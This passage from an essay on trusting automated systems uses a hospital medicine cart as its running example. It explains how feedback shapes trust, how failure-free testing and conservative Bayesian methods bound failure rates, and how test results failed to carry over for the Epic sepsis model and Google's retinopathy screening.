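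The nurse who has stopped reading labels is in much the same position as the participants in the second experiment, while a colleague who still reads the labels gets feedback on every packet.

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports an experiment on prediction in which feedback about outcomes affected people's trust in an AI system more, and more reliably, than making the system's workings interpretable. Neither had much effect on how well people performed.

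People may misjudge a system's accuracy even when they can see every error. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, asked 107 people to check three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had looked for human faces. The system was right about 80% of the images in every round. After each round, participants estimated its accuracy, having been told not to count. Their estimates fell slightly from the first round to the third, and the round accounted for about 2% of the variation in them.

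In two further experiments, participants thought a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science was improving, although its accuracy again had not changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people lose patience with the system when it misses a face because the mistake is obvious, while the texts, where participants could also judge which words mattered most, leave more room for opinion. Whatever the cause, counting the errors would have corrected both impressions. The hospital might therefore learn more by having a nurse record the cart's errors than by asking staff whether the cart has improved.

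### Seeing a machine make mistakes

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, people lost trust even when the algorithm predicted better than humans did. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had reported a similar finding in 2002. If people always reacted this way, experience would put them off nearly every machine, since nearly every machine eventually makes a mistake.

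In 2016, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore later described cases of algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion. When people predicted things like the popularity of songs, they gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice from a human expert. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement.

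Yin and colleagues' participants followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong about a fifth of the dates. However, they had only read the total and had not seen the individual mistakes. Watching an automated cart go to the wrong bed may reduce people's trust in it more than reading its error total in a report.

Jones and colleagues directly compared reactions to AI and human advisers in a fourth experiment with 386 people, some of whom acted as the human advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. People ended up agreeing with AI advisers in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%.

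Some of the advisers were right in only half of the first four conversations. Of these, the AI advisers won 74% of their first disagreements and 55% of those in the fifth conversation, while the human advisers went from 50% to 45%. The AI advisers seem to have lost more influence because of their mistakes, as algorithm aversion would predict, but they started so much higher that they still won more often than the human advisers in the fifth conversation.

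Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and less once errors came to light. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to an assistant once it had a good record. This early reliance matters for the thesis that only experience yields trust, because participants had not used this assistant before. Many had probably used other chatbots, though, and may have drawn on that experience.

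In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but on average at about half the speed that probability theory prescribes. In their experiment, 240 people made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept the output of a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. The result is evidence against the view that people generally overreact to errors, because overreaction would make them revise their beliefs faster than the evidence justifies.

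Behaviour also seems to lag behind reliability. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people depended more on automation as its reliability rose, but by less than the improvement warranted. These findings make algorithm aversion a poor description of how people learn from experience in general, though they don't rule it out, because an average can hide a strong reaction to one memorable mistake.

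### Whether experience is the better guide

A reported test figure influences people most before they have seen any results, and it may change what they say about a machine without changing how they use it. First-hand experience with feedback usually influences behaviour more. People can give a source more weight than it deserves, so this greater influence does not make experience the better guide.

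In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, the stated 90% accuracy came from a test on 500 people's dates, and the 80% score came from 20 dates. If the two sets of dates were alike, it would make sense to pool them, which gives 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%. The same calculation for the model with a stated accuracy of 60% gives 60.8%. Someone who pooled the results would have seen almost as large a difference between the two models after the first half as before it, but the effect of the stated figure on participants shrank by about four fifths.

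Participants knew only that the earlier data set was large, and they may have suspected that its dates were different from the ones they saw. If so, 20 cases of their own could have been more informative than 500 of somebody else's. But that would be because the cases were more relevant, so a stranger's report on the same 20 dates would have been just as useful.

People also apply experience from one task to others where it may not be relevant. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, someone whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task expected 3 to 4 points more of it at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed from task to task. For example, a user who had seen it correct grammar well would expect more of its travel plans.

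Experience did correct some false beliefs. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants recognized an inflated claim within a day, and feedback taught many of Jones and colleagues' participants to resist an assistant that was always wrong. But feedback could also do harm. In the third experiment, the assistant that had been right four times talked 67% of people out of a correct answer if they had received feedback on its record, compared with 38% if they had not. It was reasonable to give some credit to an assistant that had been right every time, and the first four conversations could not have shown people that it had been instructed to argue for the wrong answer in the fifth.

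## What tests and use can each show about failure

Probability theory sets a standard for how much weight people should give test results and experience, which may differ from the weight they actually give them. The simplest calculation needs only the maker's 3,000 trial deliveries without a failure.

### What 3,000 clean deliveries support

Suppose the cart has the same chance *p* of going to the wrong patient on every delivery, regardless of earlier outcomes. The chance of *n* correct deliveries in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cart with a 1 in 100 chance of error would almost certainly make a mistake within 3,000 deliveries, but one with a 1 in 10,000 chance would complete them all correctly about 74% of the time. So the clean run is strong evidence against a failure probability of 1 in 100 and hardly any evidence against 1 in 10,000.

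To get a bound from this, statisticians choose a confidence level, often 95%, and find the failure probability at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the cart, it gives 3/3,000, so if the trials resemble real use, the failure probability is at most about 1 in 1,000 at a 95% confidence level.

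In a hospital that requests 200 deliveries a day, a cart that made 1 mistake in 1,000 deliveries would take a packet to the wrong patient about every five days. The cart may be much better than that, but 3,000 trials can't show it. If one of the 3,000 had gone wrong, the bound would have risen to about 1 in 630, and the maker would have needed about 4,740 trials in total, with no second mistake, to get back to 1 in 1,000. A higher confidence level also takes more trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives 4,602 clean tests as the number needed for 99% confidence in the same bound.

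They also list what the calculation assumes. Whoever checks the results must notice every failure, and the tests must present each situation as often as real use does. (Trials often fall short of the second requirement, for reasons that need separate treatment.)

The 95% confidence level is easily mistaken for the probability that the cart meets the bound, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two are very different. Suppose that, of 10,000 new cart designs, 100 never go wrong and 9,900 go wrong on average once in 900 deliveries. If each design makes 3,000 trial deliveries, all the perfect designs will have a clean run, but so will about 350 of the others, by luck. More than three quarters of the designs that pass will therefore be worse than 1 in 1,000, even though each clean run supports that bound at 95% confidence.

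So the manager's confidence in the cart should depend partly on what she had reason to believe before the trials. Bayesian methods account for this explicitly. They start with a prior, which is a probability that reflects the earlier evidence, and adjust it as results come in, as the Beta model did for the nurse's trust.

### Rates too low to test

The bound is about 3/*n*, so showing that a system is ten times safer takes ten times as many trials without a failure. If the cart's 3,000 trials took a month, supporting a bound of 1 in a million would take more than 80 years at the same rate.

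Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

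That distance would only show that the death rate is below the human one. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it happens more often. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, but only after someone has decided to deploy it.

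Aviation has an even more demanding target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The figure isn't absurd, since it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they doubted that anyone could verify it by testing. If an observer starts with no view about how often a system fails, and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

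$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. So to have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion of them, which would take about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean trials give the manager only even odds that the next 3,000 deliveries will be clean, if she has no other evidence.

Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about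 once in 5,000 years of running.

Anyone who claims a very low failure rate before use therefore needs strong evidence of another kind, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof about the software or the maker's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini are fairly pessimistic about these too. A proof applies to a formal description of the system, and the description may be wrong. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a maker whose ten previous carts all succeeded, the probability is 11/12. That is good evidence, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new cart does not meet the target.

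How much such evidence helps depends on its strength. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, recalculated the 275 million miles for someone who already had some confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. Someone 90% confident of this would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars were at least as safe as humans. Someone only 10% confident would need 476 million, because the researchers made the most pessimistic assumptions possible about the remaining 90%.

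### Doubt about the evaluation

Even thorough evaluations are sometimes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions two examples from projects that had spent heavily on checking: early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

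In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose including this possibility in the estimate of risk. They consider the first uses of a new system, such as the first flights of a newly certified aircraft. The probability of an accident on the next use is at most

$$p_L q_L + (1-p_L)q_H$$

Here *q*<sub>L</sub> is the low failure probability that the evaluation is supposed to have established, and *p*<sub>L</sub> is the probability that this claim is true. If the claim is false, the failure probability is at most *q*<sub>H</sub>.

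Suppose assessors are 99% sure that the accident rate is one in a billion flights, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then about 1 in a billion, and the second is 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the evaluation is wrong. Proving a claim of one in a trillion with the same 99% certainty would hardly change the total, but becoming 99.9% sure of the original claim would reduce it to a tenth.

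For the cart, suppose the manager is 95% sure that the failure probability on her wards is at most 1 in 1,000, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 20. The bound is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00345$$

or 3.45 wrong deliveries per 1,000. The 5% doubt contributes 2.5 of the 3.45.

Her 95% is a judgement about the cart on her wards. She can't copy it from the confidence level of the trials, because that level doesn't include the chance that the trials were unlike her wards. She also needs a reason for the 1 in 20, perhaps that staff could hardly miss a higher error rate in the cart's first few days. Without that limit, *q*<sub>H</sub> would be 1 and the bound would be about 51 per 1,000.

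Regulators faced this kind of doubt in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The original requirement was at most one failure per 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could make up the difference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

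They worked out when that would be justified. If the only evidence is the assessor's prior and the worst case is a system that always fails, the assessor has to be 99.91% sure of 1 in 10,000 before she can use 1 in 1,000 in later calculations. Being "reasonably confident" is not nearly enough. (Later tests that represented real demands did support the 1 in 1,000 for Sizewell B.)

### What clean use adds

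Use without failures reduces the doubt because a system that fails often would probably have failed by now. If the cart made a mistake on an average of one delivery in 20, it would have only about a 36% chance of completing its first 20 on the wards without one. After 20 deliveries without a mistake, the manager should think it much less likely that the cart fails this often than the 5% she started with.

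She has to be careful about what she treats as the worst case, though. After 100 clean deliveries, a failure probability of 1 in 20 is scarcely believable, but 1 in 90 is still possible, and it now contributes more to the risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore look for the worst case again after each run of clean uses. They use the doubt formula with each possibility weighted by how likely it was to produce the clean run. After *n* clean uses, the bound is the largest value of

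$$\frac{p_L q_L(1-q_L)^n + (1-p_L)z(1-z)^n}{p_L(1-q_L)^n + (1-p_L)(1-z)^n}$$

where *z* is the failure probability if the claim is false. For the cart, *z* can be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. With no use at all, *n* is zero, the worst *z* is 1 in 20, and the result is 3.45 per 1,000 as before.

The table compares further use with further trials. In the row for more trials, the maker completes another 27,000 clean deliveries at its own site, which would support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The manager is 95% sure of this stronger claim. Her 5% doubt remains because her wards may be unlike the site.

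| Further evidence | Bound on wrong deliveries per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| 27,000 more clean trials at the maker's site | 2.60 |
| 20 clean deliveries on the wards | 1.93 |
| 100 clean deliveries on the wards | 1.19 |
| 1,000 clean deliveries on the wards | 1.02 |

Twenty deliveries on the wards reduce the bound more than 27,000 further trials at the maker's site do. Even an unlimited number of failure-free trials at the site could not bring the bound below 2.5, because they provide no evidence about whether the wards are different.

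This gives the thesis about experience some support, though the calculation measures confidence, not trust. The same rules of inference apply to evidence from tests and from use. A correct delivery isn't stronger evidence because a patient was waiting for the medicine. Its value as evidence depends on whether it was made under the cart's operating conditions, as deliveries in real use are. Use can therefore remove a doubt that more of the same tests cannot. Different tests might remove it too. If the cart carried dummy packets around the wards for a week, the manager could count those deliveries in the same way, as long as staff and patients treated the cart as they would in real use.

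Use without accidents sometimes reduces the bound more slowly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessors are 80% sure of a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and know nothing about the worst case. They need about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can believe that the probability is even as low as 1 in 10,000.

Use without failures also cannot take the bound below the original claim. After a million correct deliveries, the formula would still give the manager a bound of about 1 in 1,000, although everyone would by then believe that the cart was much better than that. This is because she never stated how likely she thought any lower figure was, so the method uses the worst case, in which the cart only just meets the claim. To get a lower bound, she needs a prior belief in a stronger claim.

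### How far ahead a clean record reaches

A stronger possibility is that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. If a cart's software had no design fault that could send medicine to the wrong patient, the cart would never make that mistake because of such a fault, however long it ran. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines a prior probability of faultlessness, *P*, with a record of clean use. This method and the previous calculation are both forms of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

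The manager can also use the method to work out how likely the cart is to get through the next month without a mishap, which is more practical for her to know than the failure probability. The "confidence horizon", as Bishop and colleagues call it, is the amount of future use for which she can be sufficiently confident of no mishap.

Suppose the cart has made *T* deliveries on the wards without a mishap, and she wants to know whether the next *T* will also be free of mishaps. With probability *P* the cart is faultless and will have none. With probability 1 − *P* it has a fault, and each delivery has some unknown probability *q* of a mishap. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty cart completes *T* deliveries without a mishap, which is (1 − *q*)^*T*. Since *q* can be anything between 0 and 1, so can *x*.

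Before any deliveries, the chance that the cart is faulty, completes the first *T* cleanly and then has a mishap in the next *T* is (1 − *P*)*x*(1 − *x*). The chance that it completes the first *T* cleanly, whether faulty or not, is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of a mishap in the next *T* deliveries, given that the first *T* were clean:

$$f(x) = \frac{(1-P)\,x(1-x)}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

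If *x* is close to 0, the cart would fail so often that the clean record has practically ruled the fault out. If *x* is close to 1, the fault shows itself so rarely that the next *T* deliveries will probably be clean too. The worst case is in between. Setting the derivative of *f* to zero gives

$$(1-P)x^2 + 2Px - P = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

Putting this back into *f* gives the largest possible risk:

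$$f_{\max} = \frac{1-\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

With *P* = 0.82, the square root is about 0.906 and the largest risk is 0.094/1.906, or just under 5%. So if the manager was 82% sure that the cart was faultless, then after *T* deliveries without a mishap she can be at least 95% sure of *T* more without one. If *T* is 3,000, the risk is largest when a faulty cart would go wrong about once in 4,000 deliveries.

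Nobody knows the faulty cart's failure probability, so she may want to spread it over many values instead of fixing it at one. This can only improve the forecast. If *x* is the chance of one clean run, the chance of two in a row is then the average of *x*², which is never less than the square of the average of *x*. Strigini and Povyakalo prove the general result for any lengths of past and future use.

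To look further ahead, she needs a higher *P*. For a future period *k* times as long as the past one, (1 − *x*) in the top line becomes (1 − *x*ᵏ), and Bishop and colleagues calculate the *P* required for a 95% probability of no mishap:

| Future use, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior probability of faultlessness needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
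| 100 | 0.95 |

With *P* = 0.92, *T* clean uses support confidence in about 5*T* more uses. At the bottom of the table, the required prior nearly equals the probability she wants to end up with, so the clean record adds very little. A month of good service is useful evidence about the next month or two, but confidence in the next eight years has to come almost entirely from what she knew before the cart arrived.

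The clean trials could also count towards *T* if they resembled the wards closely enough. Earlier, with no prior view, 3,000 clean trials gave her only even odds that the next 3,000 deliveries would all be clean. With *P* = 0.82, the same trials give her 95%. The difference comes from her reasons for thinking the cart might have no fault at all.

### Expanding in stages

The confidence horizon gives a rule for staged deployment. Strigini's talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* gives the example of a company that operates one self-driving vehicle for a year without a mishap. If that gives the company enough confidence in five more vehicle-years, it can run five vehicles for the next year. If those are also free of mishaps, it has six mishap-free vehicle-years and can run another thirty. The fleet can grow very quickly without the company ever accepting more than the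 chosen risk for the next stage.

A faultless system will never have a mishap of this kind, so with *P* = 0.92 the probability of a mishap at any stage is at most 8%, however many stages there are. Expanding slowly means that fewer copies of a faulty system are in use when the first mishap happens, and that the operator has more time to notice the problem and stop them, but it doesn't make the system less likely to have a fault.

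The horizon is an amount of use, so how long it lasts depends on the size of the fleet. If the hospital keeps one cart and has *k* = 5, a clean year supports five more years. If it keeps adding carts, they will complete the same number of future deliveries in less time.

Suppose it adds carts at a constant rate, starting from none. The number of carts in use grows in proportion to the time *t*, and the total number of deliveries grows in proportion to *t*². If the horizon in calendar time is *h*, the total at time *t* + *h* has to be (*k* + 1) times the total at time *t*, so

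$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)t^2, \quad\text{and}\quad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

For *k* = 1, *h* is about 0.41*t*, so a clean year supports only five more months instead of twelve. For *k* = 5, it supports about seventeen months instead of sixty. The rate at which the hospital adds carts doesn't matter, provided it stays the same.

A sudden expansion has a larger effect. Bishop and colleagues describe a company that tests five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. With *k* = 5, its 120 vehicle-months of clean use support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use those up, but the growing fleet will use them up in about ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, its horizon never falls below 15.4 months. It may prefer the slower start because a ten-month horizon leaves less time to discover problems and change plans.

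### Where the starting belief comes from

All of these forecasts depend on *P*, which the method doesn't supply. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence for it. The same organisation may have made similar products that were faultless, or it may have checked the new one with methods known to catch nearly all faults. The difficulty with both is that nobody can be certain an earlier product was faultless; at most, its owners know that it ran for a long time without trouble.

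A better-supported belief might be that the failure probability is either zero or very small. The forecasts are then almost the same over short periods, but they eventually reach the same limit as the doubt formula. If "very small" means 1 in 1,000, the pessimistic calculation will still use that figure after a billion uses without a failure. Bishop and colleagues call this result "neither useful nor credible". They recommend continuing to test and analyse the system while it is in use, so that the starting belief can improve as well.

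Faultlessness is also implausible for many systems. Bishop and colleagues think it may be realistic for a simple safety device in a controlled environment, such as one that stops a mine truck when something is in its way. They don't expect it of the whole control system of a car in city traffic, especially if the system depends on machine learning. The medicine cart has parts of both kinds. Its steering through crowded corridors may be complicated, but the rule that a drawer unlocks only after the cart scans the right wristband is simple. If that rule works, bad steering alone will not give a patient somebody else's medicine. *P* covers only design faults, so it does not cover a broken scanner.

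It would be useful to know how often systems that pass a given kind of assessment are faultless. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing this theory of certification experimentally. They noted that counting the failures prevented is no way to judge the standards for the most critical software, because engineers expect no failures at all. Until such evidence exists, a figure like 0.82 or 0.92 is largely the judgement of expert software assessors, few of whom have made many such predictions and soon learned the results. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts mostly judge probabilities well in fields where they get that experience, as weather forecasters do.

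An assessor who distrusts her own judgement might choose a pessimistic prior to be cautious, but this can make her predictions optimistic once the cart has a clean record. Suppose she gives faultlessness a probability of 0.5 and assumes that a faulty cart's failure probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She is then assuming that faulty carts fail on half their deliveries on average. Carts that bad usually fail within a few deliveries, so 100 clean deliveries seem to remove nearly all doubt, and she would calculate a 99.5% probability that the next 100 will be clean. The worst-case method, with the same 0.5 probability of faultlessness, gives only 83%.

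### When the forecasts break down

A single mishap caused by a design fault reduces both the probability of faultlessness and the whole forecast to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage. When a product that was supposed to be practically free of faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the cause. If they repair it, the repaired version is a new product that needs a new argument.

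That response suits a cart that should never deliver to the wrong patient, but it works less well for a system whose occasional failures are acceptable. If the hospital could tolerate one late delivery of an urgent drug in 10,000, a cart that exactly met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one late delivery in its first 1,000. After a single late delivery, the manager therefore couldn't tell whether the cart was unreliable or just unlucky. After several hundred thousand deliveries she could count the late ones, but Bishop and colleagues admit that their method doesn't cover the period in between.

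The forecasts also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini calls this a "stationary world" and notes that manufacturers keep updating their vehicles. Use without failures in one season or region may also be a poor guide to how the system will perform in another.

Another assumption is that one delivery's outcome doesn't affect the next. A faulty map that sent the cart to the wrong bed might do so on every delivery until somebody reset it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied assessors who are not sure that outcomes are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can have even less after a long run of successes. This can happen because even an unreliable system can have long runs without failure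 if each outcome tends to repeat the one before. An unbroken run may then suggest dependence as much as reliability, and in some of their cases a few scattered failures would have been more reassuring than none.

Finally, the record has to be accurate, and it may not be once the nurses stop reading labels. Records can also lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied safety software that allows or blocks a vehicle's next move, and that can fail by blocking a safe move or allowing a dangerous one. When the logs recorded failures without their type, even an assessor who tried to use them cautiously could become far too optimistic. Similarly, a scanner can fail by keeping a drawer locked for the right patient or by opening it for the wrong one. If the incident file records both failures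 under one heading, the manager can't use it alone to forecast how often patients will get the wrong medicine.

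## Carrying evidence into an unfamiliar setting

The cart's 3,000 clean trials support a bound of 1 in 1,000 only if each situation arises in the hospital's wards about as often as it did in the trials, and it may not. A setting is unfamiliar, relative to the evidence, if it contains situations that were absent where people gathered the evidence, or if the same situations occur more or less often. A change in frequency is easy to overlook because nothing new seems to be happening, but it can alter the failure probability of an unchanged system.

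### The same cart in two places

Suppose the cart operates in only two situations. Usually the patient is in the bed the pharmacy has on file, and the cart goes to the wrong patient once in 10,000 deliveries. Sometimes the patient has moved since the pharmacy loaded the drawers, and then it goes to the wrong patient once in 100 deliveries. Patients rarely move at the maker's test site, but they often do on the manager's wards.

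| | Maker's site | Manager's wards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries to patients who have moved | 1% | 20% |
| Errors per 10,000 deliveries, patient in the recorded bed | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Errors per 10,000 deliveries, patient has moved | 1 | 20 |
| All errors per 10,000 deliveries | 1.99 | 20.8 |

The cart is about ten times as likely to fail on the wards, although it is equally good at each kind of delivery in both places. The general rule appears in Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*:

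$$\text{failure probability} = t_1q_1 + t_2q_2 + \dots + t_nq_n$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the share of uses that involve situation *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance of failure in that situation. The maker can lower the *q*s by building a better cart, but the *t*s depend on the hospital.

With these figures, a cart at the maker's site would complete 3,000 deliveries without an error about 55% of the time, so the maker need not have done anything dishonest. The same number of deliveries on the wards would produce about six errors.

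The trials are weak evidence about the wards because only about 30 of the 3,000 involved a patient who had moved. All 30 of those deliveries succeeded, but that shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for such patients is below about 1 in 10. If a fifth of deliveries on the wards are to such patients, as many as 1 in 50 of all deliveries there could go wrong, and the manager would have little reason to suspect it from the trials.

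A tester who knows which situations are hard can improve a trial by including more of them. If 30% of the trial deliveries had gone to patients who had moved, the cart would have made about nine errors and the maker would have found the problem. An error-free run in such a trial would support the same bound for the wards, where deliveries are easier. Salako and colleagues allow the tester in this kind of stress test to change how often each type of situation occurs, but require the situations within each type to resemble those in real use. They also caution that the tester may be wrong about which situations are hard.

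### When nobody knows the frequencies

Testers can't draw a random sample of the situations that a military robot will meet on its next deployment, because there is no list of them. A pollster can draw names at random from a register, so she can learn a lot about fifty million voters by questioning a thousand of them, and the size of the population hardly matters.

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper for the US Department of Defense, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems because "the relevant sampling distributions are likely to be unknown". An enemy makes this problem worse, since he may look for whatever the machine handles badly and do it more often. There are also too many combinations of inputs, memory contents and possible actions to test them all. A small change in the inputs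 can produce a very different action, so a tester can't safely assume that a machine that coped with two similar situations will cope with one in between.

They exempt simple devices. An anti-lock braking system compares readings from an easily understood sensor with a threshold, and ordinary testing works well for it.

The manager is better off than the military planner. She can learn from the hospital's records how often patients change beds and adjust the trial results for that. She can't adjust them for something nobody has thought of, such as a patient whose wristband is on his ankle because of a drip. But if the cart carries dummy packets around her own wards, it will encounter such patients as often as they occur there, and she won't need to list the situations beforehand. Sampling fails when the tester has to imitate the setting from a distance, or when the setting doesn't exist yet.

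### Test results that did not carry over

In 2018 the American company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%.

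Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model ranked patients with sepsis as higher risk than patients without it 76–83% of the time. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the time, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. At the same alert setting, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

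Singh attributed the result to how Epic had defined and timed sepsis, although people often cite the case as a model failing in a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and ignored scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had answered a less useful question. The cart's maker could do something similar by counting a delivery as correct if the cart reached the bed on file, even if a different patient was in it.

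The hospital also mattered. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for 922,754 patients and reported a figure of 65%. Chance could explain very little of the variation between results.

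That model is now mostly of historical interest, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

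| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic had reported 83–86% for this version, so its figure carried over fairly well, but the alert threshold did not. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a stay, which would explain why it did best where more cases began in the emergency department.

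All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so the results do not show how an unadjusted copy would perform. Testing it in real use also created a difficulty of its own. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to do exactly that. The model could then look more accurate because people were acting on it. (Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.)

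Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, went wrong in another way. Before any clinic in Thailand used it, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested it on photographs from the national screening programme (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). It detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders. But this figure excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, which the system or the local grader had judged too poor to assess. The researchers warned that excluding them might have made the system look more accurate than it was.

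Google's researchers then observed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the image quality the system required and what the clinics could produce. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said she and her colleagues had screened only ten patients in two hours.

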